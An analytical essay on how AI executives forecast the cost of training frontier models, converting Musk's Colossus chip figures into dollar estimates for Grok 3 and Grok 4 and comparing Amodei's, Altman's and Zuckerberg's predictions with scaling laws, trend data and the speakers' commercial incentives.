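Musk runs both xAI, which makes the Grok models, and the carmaker Tesla. In 2024 he described Grok in numbers of chips and gave dollar figures only for Tesla or for the industry in general.

On January 26 Elon Musk posted on X about a supercomputer that Tesla planned to build in New York state. He wrote that $500 million was a large sum but would buy only 10,000 H100s, and that Tesla would spend more than that on Nvidia hardware during the year. He put the "table stakes" for being competitive in AI at "at least several billion dollars per year at this point". International Business Times UK's *Elon Musk Compares Staying Competitive In AI Space* (2024) presented this as a warning about what Tesla needed for its long-term survival, but in the posts it quotes, he wrote only about staying competitive.

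By April 28 he had raised his threshold. In a post reproduced by Fortune (2024), he wrote that Tesla would spend around $10 billion that year on training and inference combined, and that "any company not spending at this level, and doing so efficiently, cannot compete". This figure has little to do with the cost of a model, although it matches the price in Amodei's forecasts. It was one year's budget for Tesla, which does not make Grok. It also included inference, mainly inside the cars, so part of the money paid for computers installed in Tesla's vehicles.

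Musk forecast Grok's computing needs in an interview with Nicolai Tangen that April. Data Center Dynamics reported his estimate that Grok 2 took about 20,000 H100s to train, and that Grok 3 and later models would require 100,000. He did not give a price for either. He expected electricity supply to replace the chip shortage as the industry's main constraint over the next couple of years.

Musk added a deadline on July 22, when he announced that xAI had begun training on 100,000 H100s. He said the result would be the world's most powerful AI "by every metric by December", according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk promises "world's most powerful AI by every metric by December"* (2024). On September 2, he wrote in a post printed by Fortune (2024) that xAI had brought its 100,000-chip cluster, Colossus, online "this weekend" after 122 days of work, and that it would double to 200,000 chips within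 a few months. The two announcements are hard to reconcile, but the most likely explanation is that training started in July on part of the cluster.

When the main stage of Grok 3's training ended, Musk said it had used ten times as much computation as Grok 2, according to Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk confirms that Grok 3 is coming soon*. Five times as many chips can do ten times as much computation if each runs for about twice as long.

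### Converting 100,000 chips into dollars

Musk gave enough detail about Grok 3 for outsiders to estimate its cost. The estimate below is converted from those details, and neither he nor xAI stated it.

| Step | Assumption | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Price per chip | $500 million for a system of 10,000 H100s (Musk, January 2024) | $50,000 |
| Price of the hardware | 100,000 chips | $5 billion |
| Length of the run | September 2 to the end of December 2024 | 120 days, or 288 million chip-hours |
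| Hardware life | new chips lose 32 percent of their value in a year, as in Cottier and colleagues | $526 million of value used up |
| Energy and other running costs | about a tenth more | roughly $580 million |

Renting the same 288 million chip-hours at $2 each would cost $576 million. The close agreement is partly luck, because both calculations use the same number of chip-hours and their prices come from different years.

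International Business Times UK put a bare H100 at $25,000 to $30,000, so Musk's $50,000 per chip presumably included servers and networking. Using the bare price would cut the result by at least 40 percent, but it would leave out the equipment needed to connect the chips, which training a large model requires.

The assumed hardware life matters about as much. If the equipment loses value evenly over five years, the run costs about $360 million. Counting from the July announcement lengthens the run to 162 days and raises the cost to about $780 million. The calculation also assumes that all 100,000 chips worked on Grok 3 for the whole period, which they probably did not. Epoch AI's estimate for the next model, Grok 4, was $490 million, so $580 million may be somewhat high for Grok 3.

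None of these variations reaches $1 billion, even though the hardware cost $5 billion. At the central rate, training one model on Colossus would have cost $1 billion only after almost seven months without interruption. Doubling Colossus to 200,000 chips would raise the hardware cost to about $10 billion at Musk's price per chip, but a hundred-day run on all of them would still cost just under $1 billion.

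The same conversion applies to Zuckerberg's remarks, since Meta trained Llama 4 on a cluster of similar size. A $2 billion run on 100,000 H100s would take nearly fourteen months, so his "billions and many billions" must refer to a whole development programme or to much larger clusters that Meta had yet to build.

### Which of these claims can be checked?

Only Suleyman's remark about the $10 billion run gives both a price and a period for a single training run. Several other statements include a date but are about computation or chips, so they can be tested in those units but not directly in dollars.

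| Type of claim | Speaker and date | Claim | Noun | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dated, with a price | Suleyman, September 2023 | $10 billion is at least five years away | training run | 80,000 Hours |
| Dated, in computation or chips | Suleyman, September 2023 | 1,000 times larger within three years; 100 times at Inflection within 18 months | models | 80,000 Hours |
| Dated, in computation or chips | Zuckerberg, July 2024 | Llama 4, planned for 2025, needs almost 10 times as much as Llama 3 | compute | Meta |
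| Dated, in computation or chips | Musk, July 2024 | training on 100,000 H100s, with the result due by December | cluster | The Decoder |
| Undated | Suleyman, September 2023 | multibillion-dollar, "at some point" | training runs | 80,000 Hours |
| Undated | Altman, April 2024 | cost grows with each model, "probably" multiplicatively | model | Stanford eCorner |
| Undated | Zuckerberg, April 2024 | would publish Patel's "$10 billion model" if that helped Meta | model | Dwarkesh Podcast |
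| Undated | Musk, April 2024 | Grok 3 and later models require 100,000 H100s | chips | Data Center Dynamics |
| Undated | Zuckerberg, July 2024 | "billions and many billions of dollars" | compute | Bloomberg |
| Cluster or annual budget | Musk, January 2024 | at least several billion dollars a year to compete | annual spending | International Business Times UK |
| Cluster or annual budget | Zuckerberg, April 2024 | tens of billions of dollars, or more than $100 billion, with no year | infrastructure | Dwarkesh Podcast |
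| Cluster or annual budget | Zuckerberg, April 2024 | no one-gigawatt site in 2025 | data centre | Dwarkesh Podcast |
| Cluster or annual budget | Altman, April 2024 | $500 million, $5 billion or $50 billion a year | cash burned | Stanford eCorner |
| Cluster or annual budget | Musk, April 2024 | about $10 billion at Tesla in 2024 | training and inference | Fortune |
| Cluster or annual budget | Musk, September 2024 | 200,000 chips within a few months | cluster | Fortune |
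| Cluster or annual budget | Altman, August 2025 | "trillions of dollars" in the "not very distant future" | data centre construction | Insurance Journal |

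## Why did they expect each generation to cost ten times more?

Only Amodei regularly predicted tenfold jumps in the cost of models, but the executives gave many of the same reasons for expecting costs to rise. They argued that bigger training runs produce better models at a predictable rate, that better models bring in enough money to pay for bigger runs, and that a company that stops scaling up will lose its customers to one that doesn't. They also argued that chips and algorithms improve, so each dollar buys more every year. Amodei and Altman each published a version of this argument in early 2025.

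### Equal gains for equal multiples

The argument starts from an experiment. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained language models of up to 1.5 billion parameters on up to 23 billion tokens of web text. Amodei, then at OpenAI, guided the project and is one of the paper's authors. For each model the team recorded the loss, a measure of how badly it predicts the next token. When they divided the computation well between a bigger model and more text, loss followed a simple formula:

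loss = (C₀ ÷ C)^0.05

where C is the amount of computation in the training run and C₀ is a constant. Ten times as much computation multiplies the loss by 10^−0.05, or about 0.89, so the loss falls by 11 percent. The next factor of ten lowers it by another 11 percent. A doubling lowers it by only 3 percent, and halving it takes a millionfold increase.

This is why the executives thought in multiples. To repeat its last improvement, a company has to multiply its computation by the same factor again, which means adding a much larger amount than last time. The formula applies equally to a factor of two or three, and ten is just a convenient step on a logarithmic chart.

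The formula has held up well. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) surveys later studies and reports an exponent of about 0.05 in nearly all of them when researchers fit the same kind of curve. It also describes how OpenAI accurately forecast GPT-4's final loss on a body of its own code, using small models that took at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computation. A company that can make such forecasts knows roughly what loss it will get before it pays for the run.

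Loss can't fall forever, because nobody can predict the next word of a text perfectly. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) therefore adds a floor to the formula, and treats the result as a local fit to the data whose slope may differ elsewhere. Kaplan and colleagues expected their own version to fail by a trillion parameters and a trillion tokens, give or take a factor of ten.

Amodei told Patel in the 2023 interview *Dario Amodei (Anthropic CEO)* that the scaling laws were already "starting to bend". He thought the remaining improvements might be the most valuable, perhaps the difference between a physics paper by Einstein and one by another physicist. Kaplan and colleagues had similarly suggested that a small step closer to the floor could greatly improve quality. Neither had measured this, and Amodei admitted that the significance of the bend was hard to assess. The idea is also convenient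 for anyone who wants to keep spending, since it makes shrinking gains a reason to continue.

### Lower loss is not the same as a more useful model

Kaplan and colleagues left open whether lower loss would bring better performance on practical tasks. Three years later, Amodei told Patel that researchers could sometimes predict loss to several significant figures but still could not predict when a model would learn arithmetic or programming. He compared this to being able to predict average weather but not the weather on a particular day. He also said that nobody had a satisfying explanation of why scaling works.

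Amodei's *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, published in January 2025, described the scaling law in terms of tasks. A $1 million model might solve 20 percent of important coding tasks, a $10 million model 40 percent and a $100 million model 60 percent. Another tenfold increase might be the difference between undergraduate and PhD-level skill. He offered the percentages only as an illustration, but this reasoning has a limit, because at the same rate a $10 billion model would solve every task, and a $100 billion model could do no better unless someone found harder ones.

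Altman's essay *Three Observations* (February 2025) gives a more general version, in which a model's intelligence roughly equals the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it. He wrote that "you can spend arbitrary amounts of money" and get predictable gains. Because his rule includes the resources used to run a model, a developer could also increase the model's intelligence by giving it more computation for each answer, without a larger training run.

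### Do better models pay for the next ones?

Spending ten times as much on each equal step in ability as on the one before makes sense only if each step is also worth far more than the previous one. In *Three Observations*, Altman called the social and economic value of steadily rising intelligence "super-exponential" and concluded that he saw no reason for the growth in investment to stop soon.

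His conclusion depends heavily on that word. Suppose that each step costs ten times as much but brings only five times the value, starting with a $100 million model that is worth $800 million. The $1 billion model is then worth $4 billion, the $10 billion model $20 billion, and the $100 billion model $100 billion, which is what it cost. For the investment to stay as attractive, value has to rise at least tenfold each time. Altman gave no measurement showing that it does.

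He was also describing value to society, but a developer can spend only what it collects from customers. He says the price of using a given level of AI falls about tenfold a year, so customers keep much of the benefit and last year's model earns little.

Amodei had better evidence, although most of it arrived after his first forecasts. He told Patel in 2026 that Anthropic's revenue had gone from zero to $100 million in 2023, to $1 billion in 2024 and to $9 billion or $10 billion in 2025. Demand had grown about as fast as he once expected costs to grow. But this revenue came from several models and the products that use them, so it doesn't show what any one training run earned.

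In his invented example, even the profitable $1 billion model leaves only $3 billion towards its $10 billion successor, so investors have to provide the other $7 billion. If every number rises tenfold again, they have to provide $70 billion for the model after that. Outside funding must grow as fast as training costs until those costs rise more slowly.

Amodei told Midha in 2023 that the size of a model should grow only with the square root of the computation used to train it, with the rest of the added computation going to training on more text. A run with ten times the computation then yields a model about 3.2 times as large. Kaplan and colleagues had earlier recommended a model about five times as large, which would cost more to run. Under the rule Amodei described, the cost of serving customers rises much more slowly than the cost of training, which helps the companies, and faster chips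 reduce the cost of serving further.

The same mathematics also gives developers a reason to limit their spending on training. When Patel asked why a company would not put 70 percent of its computing into training rather than 50, Amodei answered that this would provide only 1.4 times as much computing for training. By the 2020 formula, that increase would lower loss by less than 2 percent, and in his example it would cost an extra $20 billion a year.

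### Keeping up with rivals

Amodei said that if a company stopped training to keep the profit from selling its existing models, it would fall behind and soon have no demand. Patel guessed that the profits would last two months. In 2024, Zuckerberg had defended Meta's spending with the same argument about falling behind.

Amodei judged that DeepSeek-V3 came close to American models that were 7 to 10 months older, at a good deal lower cost. If competitors can reproduce a leading model that quickly, its developer has less than a year to earn most of the money the model will ever make.

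Rivalry explains why the leading companies' budgets move together, but not why they should rise tenfold. Each developer has a reason to match the increase in spending it expects from the others, whether that is threefold or tenfold.

Spending also has a financial limit. Amodei asked whether spending $1 trillion a year on computing would bring substantially more benefit than spending $300 billion, and Patel replied that it would if a competitor was spending $1 trillion. Amodei agreed that there would be some gain, but said the competitor might go bankrupt first. He expected the industry to settle into a Cournot equilibrium, in which a few firms compete but still keep prices above their costs. Companies would push up one another's research budgets but remain profitable.

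### Cheaper computation and bigger bills

Amodei argued that progress in chips and algorithms leads developers to spend more on training. In his coding example, doubling efficiency lets a developer reach the 40 percent level for $5 million instead of $10 million. But a smarter model is worth so much, he wrote, that developers put the whole saving into building one, "limited only by the company's financial resources". He guessed that efficiency was improving about fourfold a year, counting both algorithms and hardware.

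More recent data fit the general pattern. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, reports that the computation used in frontier training runs has grown fivefold a year since 2020, while the performance per dollar of AI chips has grown about 1.49 times a year since 2023. Dividing the first rate by the second suggests that costs grow about 3.4 times a year, close to Epoch AI's own figure of 3.5.

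Yet fast progress in efficiency weakens the case for tenfold budgets. If efficiency improves fourfold a year, Amodei's figure, a company that spends 2.5 times as much each year gets the equivalent of ten times the computation. With a flat budget, it would get sixteen times as much over two years. Tenfold spending would give it forty times as much in one year, so a developer needs such budgets only if it wants its effective computation to grow much more than tenfold a year.

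A new generation of models can improve on the old one for less money, as Amodei's own company showed. Its Claude 3.5 Sonnet came out 15 months after GPT-4 and beat it on almost every benchmark. Amodei said it cost "a few $10M's" to train, whereas he had put the leading models of 2023 at about $100 million. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was a mid-sized model, though, so it is weak evidence about what the largest models cost.

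He still expected total spending to keep rising until AI was smarter than almost all humans at almost everything. He wrote that building such AI would take millions of chips and at least tens of billions of dollars, and would most likely happen in 2026 or 2027. The sum appears to be the price of the chips rather than the cost of a single training run.

### How long is a generation?

If each generation costs ten times more than the last, the date of the first $100 billion model depends on how long a generation lasts. Starting from a $1 billion model in 2024, it would arrive in 2026 with one-year generations, 2028 with two-year generations and 2030 with three-year generations.

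Amodei's first forecasts, including the one he gave Midha, assumed one year between generations. The Midha forecast dates from August 2023, according to the notes to Andreessen Horowitz's series *AI Revolution*. Recent history suggested a slower pace, since OpenAI had released GPT-3 in 2020 and GPT-4 almost three years later.

His rate had an older precedent. According to the podcast Clearer Thinking, Danny Hernandez, an early researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, helped show that the computation in the largest runs grew tenfold a year between 2012 and 2017. But chips were improving in those years, so costs must have grown more slowly than computation. The sums were also small, and raising a budget from $10,000 to $100,000 in a year is much easier than raising it from $1 billion to $10 billion.

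Construction time is another obstacle. Epoch AI estimates that a gigawatt data centre takes about two years to build. If costs rise tenfold every year, a developer has to start building the data centre for a model that costs a hundred times as much as its current one before it has earned anything from the model in between.

Developers also choose when to end a run. Zuckerberg told Patel that Meta had expected the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 to level off, but it was still improving after about 15 trillion tokens. Meta stopped training anyway, partly so it could use the chips to test ideas for Llama 4.

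### The implied growth rates

Converting each forecast into a yearly rate makes it possible to compare them with one another and with the historical trend.

| Forecast or estimate | Growth in cost per year | Time for a tenfold rise |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei, August 2023: $100 million in 2023, $10 billion in 2025 | 10 times | 1 year |
| The same forecast with $4 billion in 2025 | 6.3 times | 1.2 years |
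| $1 billion in 2024, $100 billion in 2027 | 4.6 times | 1.5 years |
| Epoch AI, November 2026 | 3.5 times | 1.8 years |
| $1 billion in 2024, $10 billion in 2026 | 3.2 times | 2 years |
| Sevilla, in Meyer, April 2024 | about 3 times | 2.1 years |
| Cottier and colleagues, 2024 | 2.4 times | 2.6 years |

The row that ends at $100 billion in 2027 combines the higher sum and the latest year that Amodei gave Tangen, but he never committed to that combination.

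Cottier and colleagues based their trend on 41 models, each among the ten that had used the most computation when it came out. The 90 percent interval for the growth rate runs from 2.0 to 2.9 times a year. Using rental prices gives almost the same rate, 2.5. Leaving out models trained on Google's own chips, whose cost is harder to estimate, raises the rate to about 3, which is still far below 10.

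Extending the trend from GPT-4's $40 million, they expected the first billion-dollar run by the start of 2027. They noted that Amodei's forecast of nearly $1 billion in 2024 was ahead of that trend. At the same rate, a $10 billion run would follow in mid-2029 and a $100 billion run in early 2032. The uncertainty interval for the growth rate alone gives a range of 2030 to 2034 for the $100 billion run. Starting from Altman's figure of $100 million for GPT-4 instead would make every date about a year earlier.

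Small differences in the annual growth rate lead to large differences in cost over several years. Jaime Sevilla, Epoch AI's director, told Meyer that costs were roughly tripling each year. Epoch AI's median projection at the time reached $140 billion by 2030, which Sevilla called "a naive extrapolation". Growth of 2.4 times a year from $40 million gives about $37 billion by the end of 2030. Lennart Heim, a researcher who had worked with Sevilla on the growth of training computation, had warned that by around the mid-2030s the hardware for a single model could in theory cost more than US GDP.

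If the cost of a training run rose tenfold every year, it would reach the limit of companies' budgets much sooner. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists a November 2026 analysis in which Josh You found that Anthropic's total spending on computing was growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. If a company spent a tenth of its computing budget on one run, and the budget grew fourfold a year while the cost of a run grew tenfold, a single run would take the whole budget after two and a half years.

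## What did the speakers stand to gain from these predictions?

Most of the executives who forecast the cost of training gained something if people believed it would be high. High expected costs justified large funding rounds, discouraged new competitors and supported some of the policies their companies wanted. These incentives don't show that any forecast was insincere. Executives also knew more about future spending than outsiders did, and they sometimes had reasons to make costs sound low.

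### Raising money

An AI developer needs cash long before its models earn any. A request for several billion dollars looks extravagant to investors who think the next model will cost $100 million, but looks like the minimum to those who think it will cost $5 billion. In February 2026, Amodei acknowledged to Patel that Anthropic was under "an incredible amount of commercial pressure" (Fortune, 2026).

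Anthropic asked for large sums from the beginning. In the 2023 conversation with Amodei, Midha recalled a call about three years earlier in which Amodei said the new company could get by with "like $500". Midha took this to mean $500,000, but Amodei meant $500 million, about a hundred times what Lambda estimated GPT-3 had cost to train.

The table sets Amodei's forecasts beside some of Anthropic's fundraising.

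| Date | Fundraising | Forecast or remark |
|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | The press reports a target of up to $5 billion over two years | – |
| August 2023 | – | $1 billion models in 2024, perhaps a $10 billion model in 2025 |
| September 25, 2023 | Amazon agrees to invest up to $4 billion | Andreessen Horowitz posts the Midha conversation |
| March 27, 2024 | Amazon invests another $2.75 billion | – |
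| April 2024 | – | Models in training cost close to $1 billion |
| Mid-2024 | – | "Ten or a hundred billion", in 2025 to 2027 |
| September 2, 2025 | Anthropic raises $13 billion | – |
| February 2026 | – | Buying too much computing could bankrupt a developer |

The early forecasts came out close to the Amazon deal, which Ludlow, Day and Bass (2023) reported on the day Andreessen Horowitz posted Amodei's conversation with Midha. But Amodei had probably made those remarks in August, and Andreessen Horowitz chose the date of the post. Amazon invested another $2.75 billion shortly before his April interviews. *Amazon injects another $2.75 billion into startup founded by siblings* (Day and Metz, 2024) reports that this investment completed the previous year's deal, so the April remarks can't have persuaded Amazon to make that deal.

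Anthropic also raised money so often that almost any interview would fall near a round. In September 2025, Anthropic (2025) announced a $13 billion round that valued the company at $183 billion. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the company had raised $141 billion in total by October 2026.

The investors' identities are more informative than the dates. Fortune (2023) reported that Amazon's deal began with $1.25 billion in cash and gave Anthropic access to Amazon's chips and cloud services. Amazon sells computing, so it could expect some of its investment to come back as revenue. For such an investor, a forecast of rising training costs also implies rising sales. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, found in Anthropic's stock market prospectus that by 2026 Amazon, Google and Microsoft were all its investors, suppliers, competitors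 and customers. These investors had less reason than most to question a high estimate of training costs.

Investors who don't sell computing have more reason to worry about high costs, because a model that costs ten times as much has to earn ten times as much to give the same return. By April 2026, there were reports of internal friction at OpenAI over compute spending. Altman and the company's finance chief, Sarah Friar, called the reports "ridiculous" in a joint statement, according to PitchBook's *OpenAI* (2026).

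### Keeping competitors out

In April 2024 CNBC asked Amodei whether AI models were becoming a commodity, a product that many suppliers sell in much the same form at close to cost. He pointed to the cost of training. If a model costs $1 billion to train, few companies can make one, and those companies may be able to charge well above the cost of serving customers. High training costs were therefore part of the case that Anthropic would one day make a profit.

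The forecasts may also have influenced people deciding whether to compete. Midha told Amodei that their audience was "a room full of founders" trying to work out whether they could build on Anthropic's platform. A founder who had just heard that models would cost billions of dollars had a good reason to become Anthropic's customer rather than its rival. Entrepreneur concluded from the Tangen interview that most startups would be unable to afford to join the race.

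Yet a forecast can only discourage people who lack better information or the money to ignore it, and the most likely competitors had both. Meta and xAI could ask Nvidia what chips cost, and Musk brought Colossus online a year after Amodei first mentioned a $10 billion model. DeepSeek came close to the American leaders' models with fewer chips. Expensive training keeps small companies out whether or not anyone talks about it, so an accurate forecast would have discouraged founders as much as an inflated one.

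Fortune (2026) reported in February that Amodei was deeply uneasy about how quickly and accidentally power had become concentrated in AI. An executive risks little by expressing such unease, and the company benefits from the concentration either way.

Anthropic's statements about its own budget are better evidence that the predictions weren't meant to scare off rivals. In January 2026 its president, Daniela Amodei, said the company had always had "a fraction" of its competitors' computing and capital, yet its models had usually been the most capable. PYMNTS's *Anthropic President Criticizes Overspending by Rivals* adds that Anthropic wanted to show that the biggest pre-training budget would not decide the next stage of competition. That message encourages smaller developers only up to a point, because Anthropic already had about $100 billion in computing commitments.

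### Supporting regulation and export controls

High training costs make regulation look easier. If only a handful of companies can afford to train a frontier model, a government can supervise those companies and leave universities and startups alone.

Critics suspect that the large companies want more than that. *Behind the AI ‘Extinction’ Power Bid* (Ahmed, September 2026) accused AI firms of using unproven warnings of extinction to justify restrictions on smaller rivals while seeking more influence over regulation. If governments required a licence for every model, large companies would gain an advantage, because they can most easily pay the lawyers and withstand the delay. But forecasts of high costs instead support a rule that covers only the most expensive models, which would burden Anthropic and spare its smaller rivals.

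Amodei also spoke against heavy licensing in the same conversation as his 2023 forecast. He told Midha that a system with 1,000 pages of paperwork and 15 licences from different bodies was "never going to work", and that authoritarian countries would get ahead. He preferred a series of gates, where a developer would have to show that its model had certain safety properties before moving to the next level of capability.

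Amodei's case for restricting chip exports to China depends more directly on cost. In his January 2025 essay on DeepSeek, he conceded that export controls would never keep a few tens of thousands of chips out of China. DeepSeek reportedly had 50,000, worth about $1 billion. He argued that smugglers can hide trade on that scale but would struggle to hide $10 billion or $100 billion. By this reasoning, the controls can hold China back only if the best AI needs far more than $1 billion of chips.

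Anthropic would gain commercially if its Chinese competitors had fewer chips, although Amodei wrote that export controls were not a way to "duck the competition". Nvidia, which sells the chips, has the opposite interest. In the summer of 2025, Fortune (2025) described an escalating "war of words" between Amodei and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang.

But the argument for export controls depends on powerful AI needing expensive hardware, and a training run can cost much less than the hardware it uses. At 2026 prices, a hundred-day run on a $10 billion site costs about $600 million. Amodei could have made the same argument while predicting that no training run would reach $1 billion. He had a policy reason to emphasise how many chips powerful AI would need, but little reason to exaggerate the cost of a single run.

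### Selling investors a lead in computing

By 2026, heavy spending had become a selling point. SpaceX merged with xAI in February, and OpenAI announced a $122 billion funding round in March, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Parekh (2026), in *AI*, noted that SpaceX went public in June, that Anthropic filed its prospectus in October, and that OpenAI's listing was likely to follow in 2027. The three companies were competing for many of the same investors.

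In April OpenAI sent its investors a memo with the subject line "Compute is the ballgame". The journalist Tae Kim obtained a copy and reported its main figures in *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors*. OpenAI put its computing capacity at 0.2 gigawatts in 2023, 0.6 in 2024 and 1.9 in 2025, and planned to reach 30 by 2030. It estimated that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts in 2025 and would have 7 or 8 by the end of 2027.

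The memo was partly an answer to Amodei. In December 2025 he had suggested that some companies were taking too much risk by committing hundreds of billions of dollars, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Says Some Tech Firms Too Risky With AI Spending* (2025). He called this "YOLO-ing", from "you only live once", slang for acting recklessly. OpenAI replied that Anthropic's caution looked "more like underestimating how fast demand would arrive" (quoted in Quartz, 2026). OpenAI also argued that spending is self-reinforcing, because better hardware and models reduce costs, and the savings pay for products that attract more customers.

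OpenAI had obvious reasons to present its most criticised expense as an advantage in the memo. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Tells Investors It Has Computing Advantage Over Anthropic* (2026) noted that critics considered the build-out too costly and that Anthropic, which had just announced a powerful new model, Mythos, was gaining ground. The memo's figures for Anthropic were OpenAI's estimates of a competitor.

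OpenAI's main point, that a shortage of computing limits how many customers a company can serve, still had some substance. Anthropic's annualised revenue had risen from $9 billion at the end of 2025 to more than $30 billion by April, and Kim found that Claude was often unavailable because too many people were using it. Such a shortage is a good reason to build data centres, but it is little evidence of how much any training run will cost.

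Anthropic soon made a similar pitch. In January 2026 it had stressed how much it achieved with less, but when it announced its Series H funding round later that year, it listed agreements for up to five gigawatts of capacity from Amazon and another five from Google and Broadcom, along with access to SpaceX's chips. It was raising money in both periods, but demand for its products had also grown enormously in between, and that alone could explain the change.

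### What the executives knew

An executive who forecasts next year's costs is partly describing orders the company has already placed. Developers reserve data centres a year or two before they use them, so Amodei could draw on contracts and budgets that outsiders couldn't see. In April 2024, he said that models costing close to $1 billion were already in training.

He and his colleagues had also followed the trend since models cost $10,000 or less to train, as he told the Council on Foreign Relations. By the time he predicted a $10 billion model, costs had risen about ten-thousandfold from that level.

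However, a speaker's inside knowledge covers their own company best and becomes much less useful after about two years. Amodei's 2023 forecast covered several developers, and its 2025 figures were near the limit of what he could have predicted from any company's orders. He had to rely on press reports for information about DeepSeek's chips.

Executives can also make a forecast come true by spending the money. Zuckerberg could ensure that Meta spent "billions" on computing by approving the budget. If rivals believe such a forecast, they may raise their own budgets to keep up, increasing costs across the industry. A correct forecast of this kind is evidence that the speaker was serious, but it doesn't show that the spending was necessary.

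At other times the same executives had reasons to make costs sound low. When Amodei wrote in January 2025 that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had cost "a few $10M's", DeepSeek's apparently low costs had just helped to cut Nvidia's share price by about 17 percent. He wanted to show that DeepSeek had done nothing extraordinary. He argued that training costs normally fall about fourfold a year, and that DeepSeek-V3 was enough worse than American models from a year before to roughly halve its expected cost again, so it should have cost an eighth as much as they did.

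DeepSeek's figure was about $6 million. If the American models had cost eight times that, or $48 million each, DeepSeek was exactly on the normal trend, and if they had cost $100 million, it was well ahead. The low figure for Sonnet therefore helped his argument. He declined to give an exact number, but the low figure may well be accurate, because Sonnet was a mid-sized model. He was also right that it was unfair to compare DeepSeek's one run with American companies' total spending.

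In one essay, Amodei gave a low cost for a past model and predicted spending of at least tens of billions of dollars on future AI. The two claims are compatible, and both supported the case for export controls. This example doesn't fit the theory that AI executives always exaggerate costs.

Amodei's remarks in February 2026 don't fit it either. A company that spends less than its rivals benefits if investors see the bigger spenders as reckless, and he told Patel that some of them were "just doing stuff because it sounds cool". But customers need to know that such a company can keep up, and Ma reports that in the same interview Amodei described Anthropic's purchases as comparable to those of the biggest players.

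### Honest error or salesmanship?

If the forecasts were mainly salesmanship, the executives might have given investors different figures in private from those they gave the public. There is little evidence on this. In April 2023 Anthropic wanted to raise up to $5 billion over two years. That roughly fits Amodei's central forecast of a $1 billion model in 2024 and one costing several billion in 2025, but it would not have paid for the $10 billion model he called possible. However, he was forecasting for the whole industry, and Anthropic could raise more money later.

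Galileo Research (2026) cites leaked projections, reported by the Wall Street Journal, that Anthropic's training costs would peak at about $30 billion and OpenAI's would be $121 billion in 2028. These appear to be annual totals. In February 2026, Amodei publicly gave the example of a company spending $50 billion a year on training and research, which is similar in size to the Anthropic figure.

Altman spoke publicly of spending "trillions", while Quartz describes an OpenAI plan to spend about $600 billion on chips and data centres by the end of the decade. A larger public figure is what one would expect from salesmanship, but Altman gave no date, and 30 gigawatts would cost about $1.1 trillion to build at 2026 prices, whoever paid for it.

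The law holds Anthropic's prospectus, part of its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), to a stricter standard than a podcast. Under the Securities Act of 1933, once a registration statement takes effect, people who buy the shares can sue the company over a false or misleading statement of an important fact, without having to prove that it meant to deceive them. The head of a private company who makes a bad guess on a podcast faces no comparable risk, although fraud law still covers deliberate lies told to raise money. Andreessen Horowitz attached a notice to the Midha conversation telling readers not to rely on its posts when judging an investment.

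Amodei had told Midha that a model might cost $10 billion in 2025. In the prospectus, Anthropic told investors that it depends on "enormous and increasing quantities of specialized compute", as quoted by Forlini, and disclosed commitments of more than $540 billion. "Enormous and increasing" is so vague that it is unlikely to prove wrong, but the commitments are contracts, which makes them much firmer evidence than a spoken forecast.

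Legal liability also biases a prospectus, because a company protects itself by listing everything that might go wrong. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, counted about 94 pages of risks in a filing of roughly 300 pages. Mowshowitz nevertheless thought Anthropic had played down the dangers of AI to sound like a normal company. For money already spent or promised, a prospectus is more reliable than an interview, but it isn't a neutral forecast.

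A forecaster who is mistaken should also change the forecast when the evidence changes. Amodei did so in part. Before 2025 began, he had changed the year when costs might reach $10 billion from 2025 to 2026. He also corrected a factual error. He had said in interviews that DeepSeek had 50,000 H100s, but he explained in a footnote to his essay that the reports described a mix of three chips, two of them versions that Nvidia could sell to China for at least part of the time. Altman gave too few dates and prices for anyone to tell whether he revised his predictions.

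Zuckerberg had less to gain from a high forecast because Meta didn't depend on venture capital. He still predicted "many billions of dollars" of computing, so the need for outside funding can't be the only reason for high forecasts, though he did have to justify Meta's capital spending to shareholders. Suleyman forecast much lower costs than Amodei, but he too had a reason to favor his own forecast. His company, Inflection, had raised about $1.5 billion and would have looked unlikely to survive if $10 billion training runs had been two years away.

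Cottier and colleagues had no model to sell, and their trend put the first billion-dollar run two or three years later than Amodei did. The gap could mean that he was exaggerating, or that he knew about orders the researchers could not see.

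## How much have the largest training runs cost so far?

The highest well-documented estimate for a single training run is Epoch AI's figure of about $490 million for Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025. A run can't cost more than its developer spent on all computing at the time, so company accounts rule out a $1 billion run at Anthropic in 2023 and all but rule out a $10 billion run at Anthropic or OpenAI before 2026. At least one developer probably passed $1 billion for a single run in 2026, but this is an inference from company budgets, not an estimate for any named model.

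### Grok 4

Epoch AI estimated the cost of training Grok 4 from what was known about Grok 3's training and an assumption about how far xAI had scaled it up. This gave an estimate of 246 million H100-hours, equivalent to 100,000 H100s running for 102 days. Epoch AI then priced those hours in two ways.

One method was to calculate the cost of renting the chips. At $1.90 to $2.20 per chip-hour, the median was $490 million. The other was to calculate the amortised cost, including electricity, which gave the same median. Each chip, with its share of networking and cooling, drew about 1.3 kilowatts on average, for a total of 310 gigawatt-hours. At 8 to 20 cents per kilowatt-hour, the electricity cost between $25 million and $62 million.

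The agreement is good evidence that the price per hour is about right, but both calculations use the same figure of 246 million hours, so it is not evidence for that figure. Epoch AI based the figure largely on xAI's public statements, which it calls "often vague", and warns of significant uncertainty.

At $2 per chip-hour, a $1 billion run takes 500 million chip-hours, about twice Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4. The 200,000 chips Musk had planned for Colossus could supply that many in 104 days. A $1 billion run for Grok 4 was therefore physically possible, but only if Epoch AI's estimate was about half the true figure.

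### GPT-4.5 and OpenAI's other models of 2024

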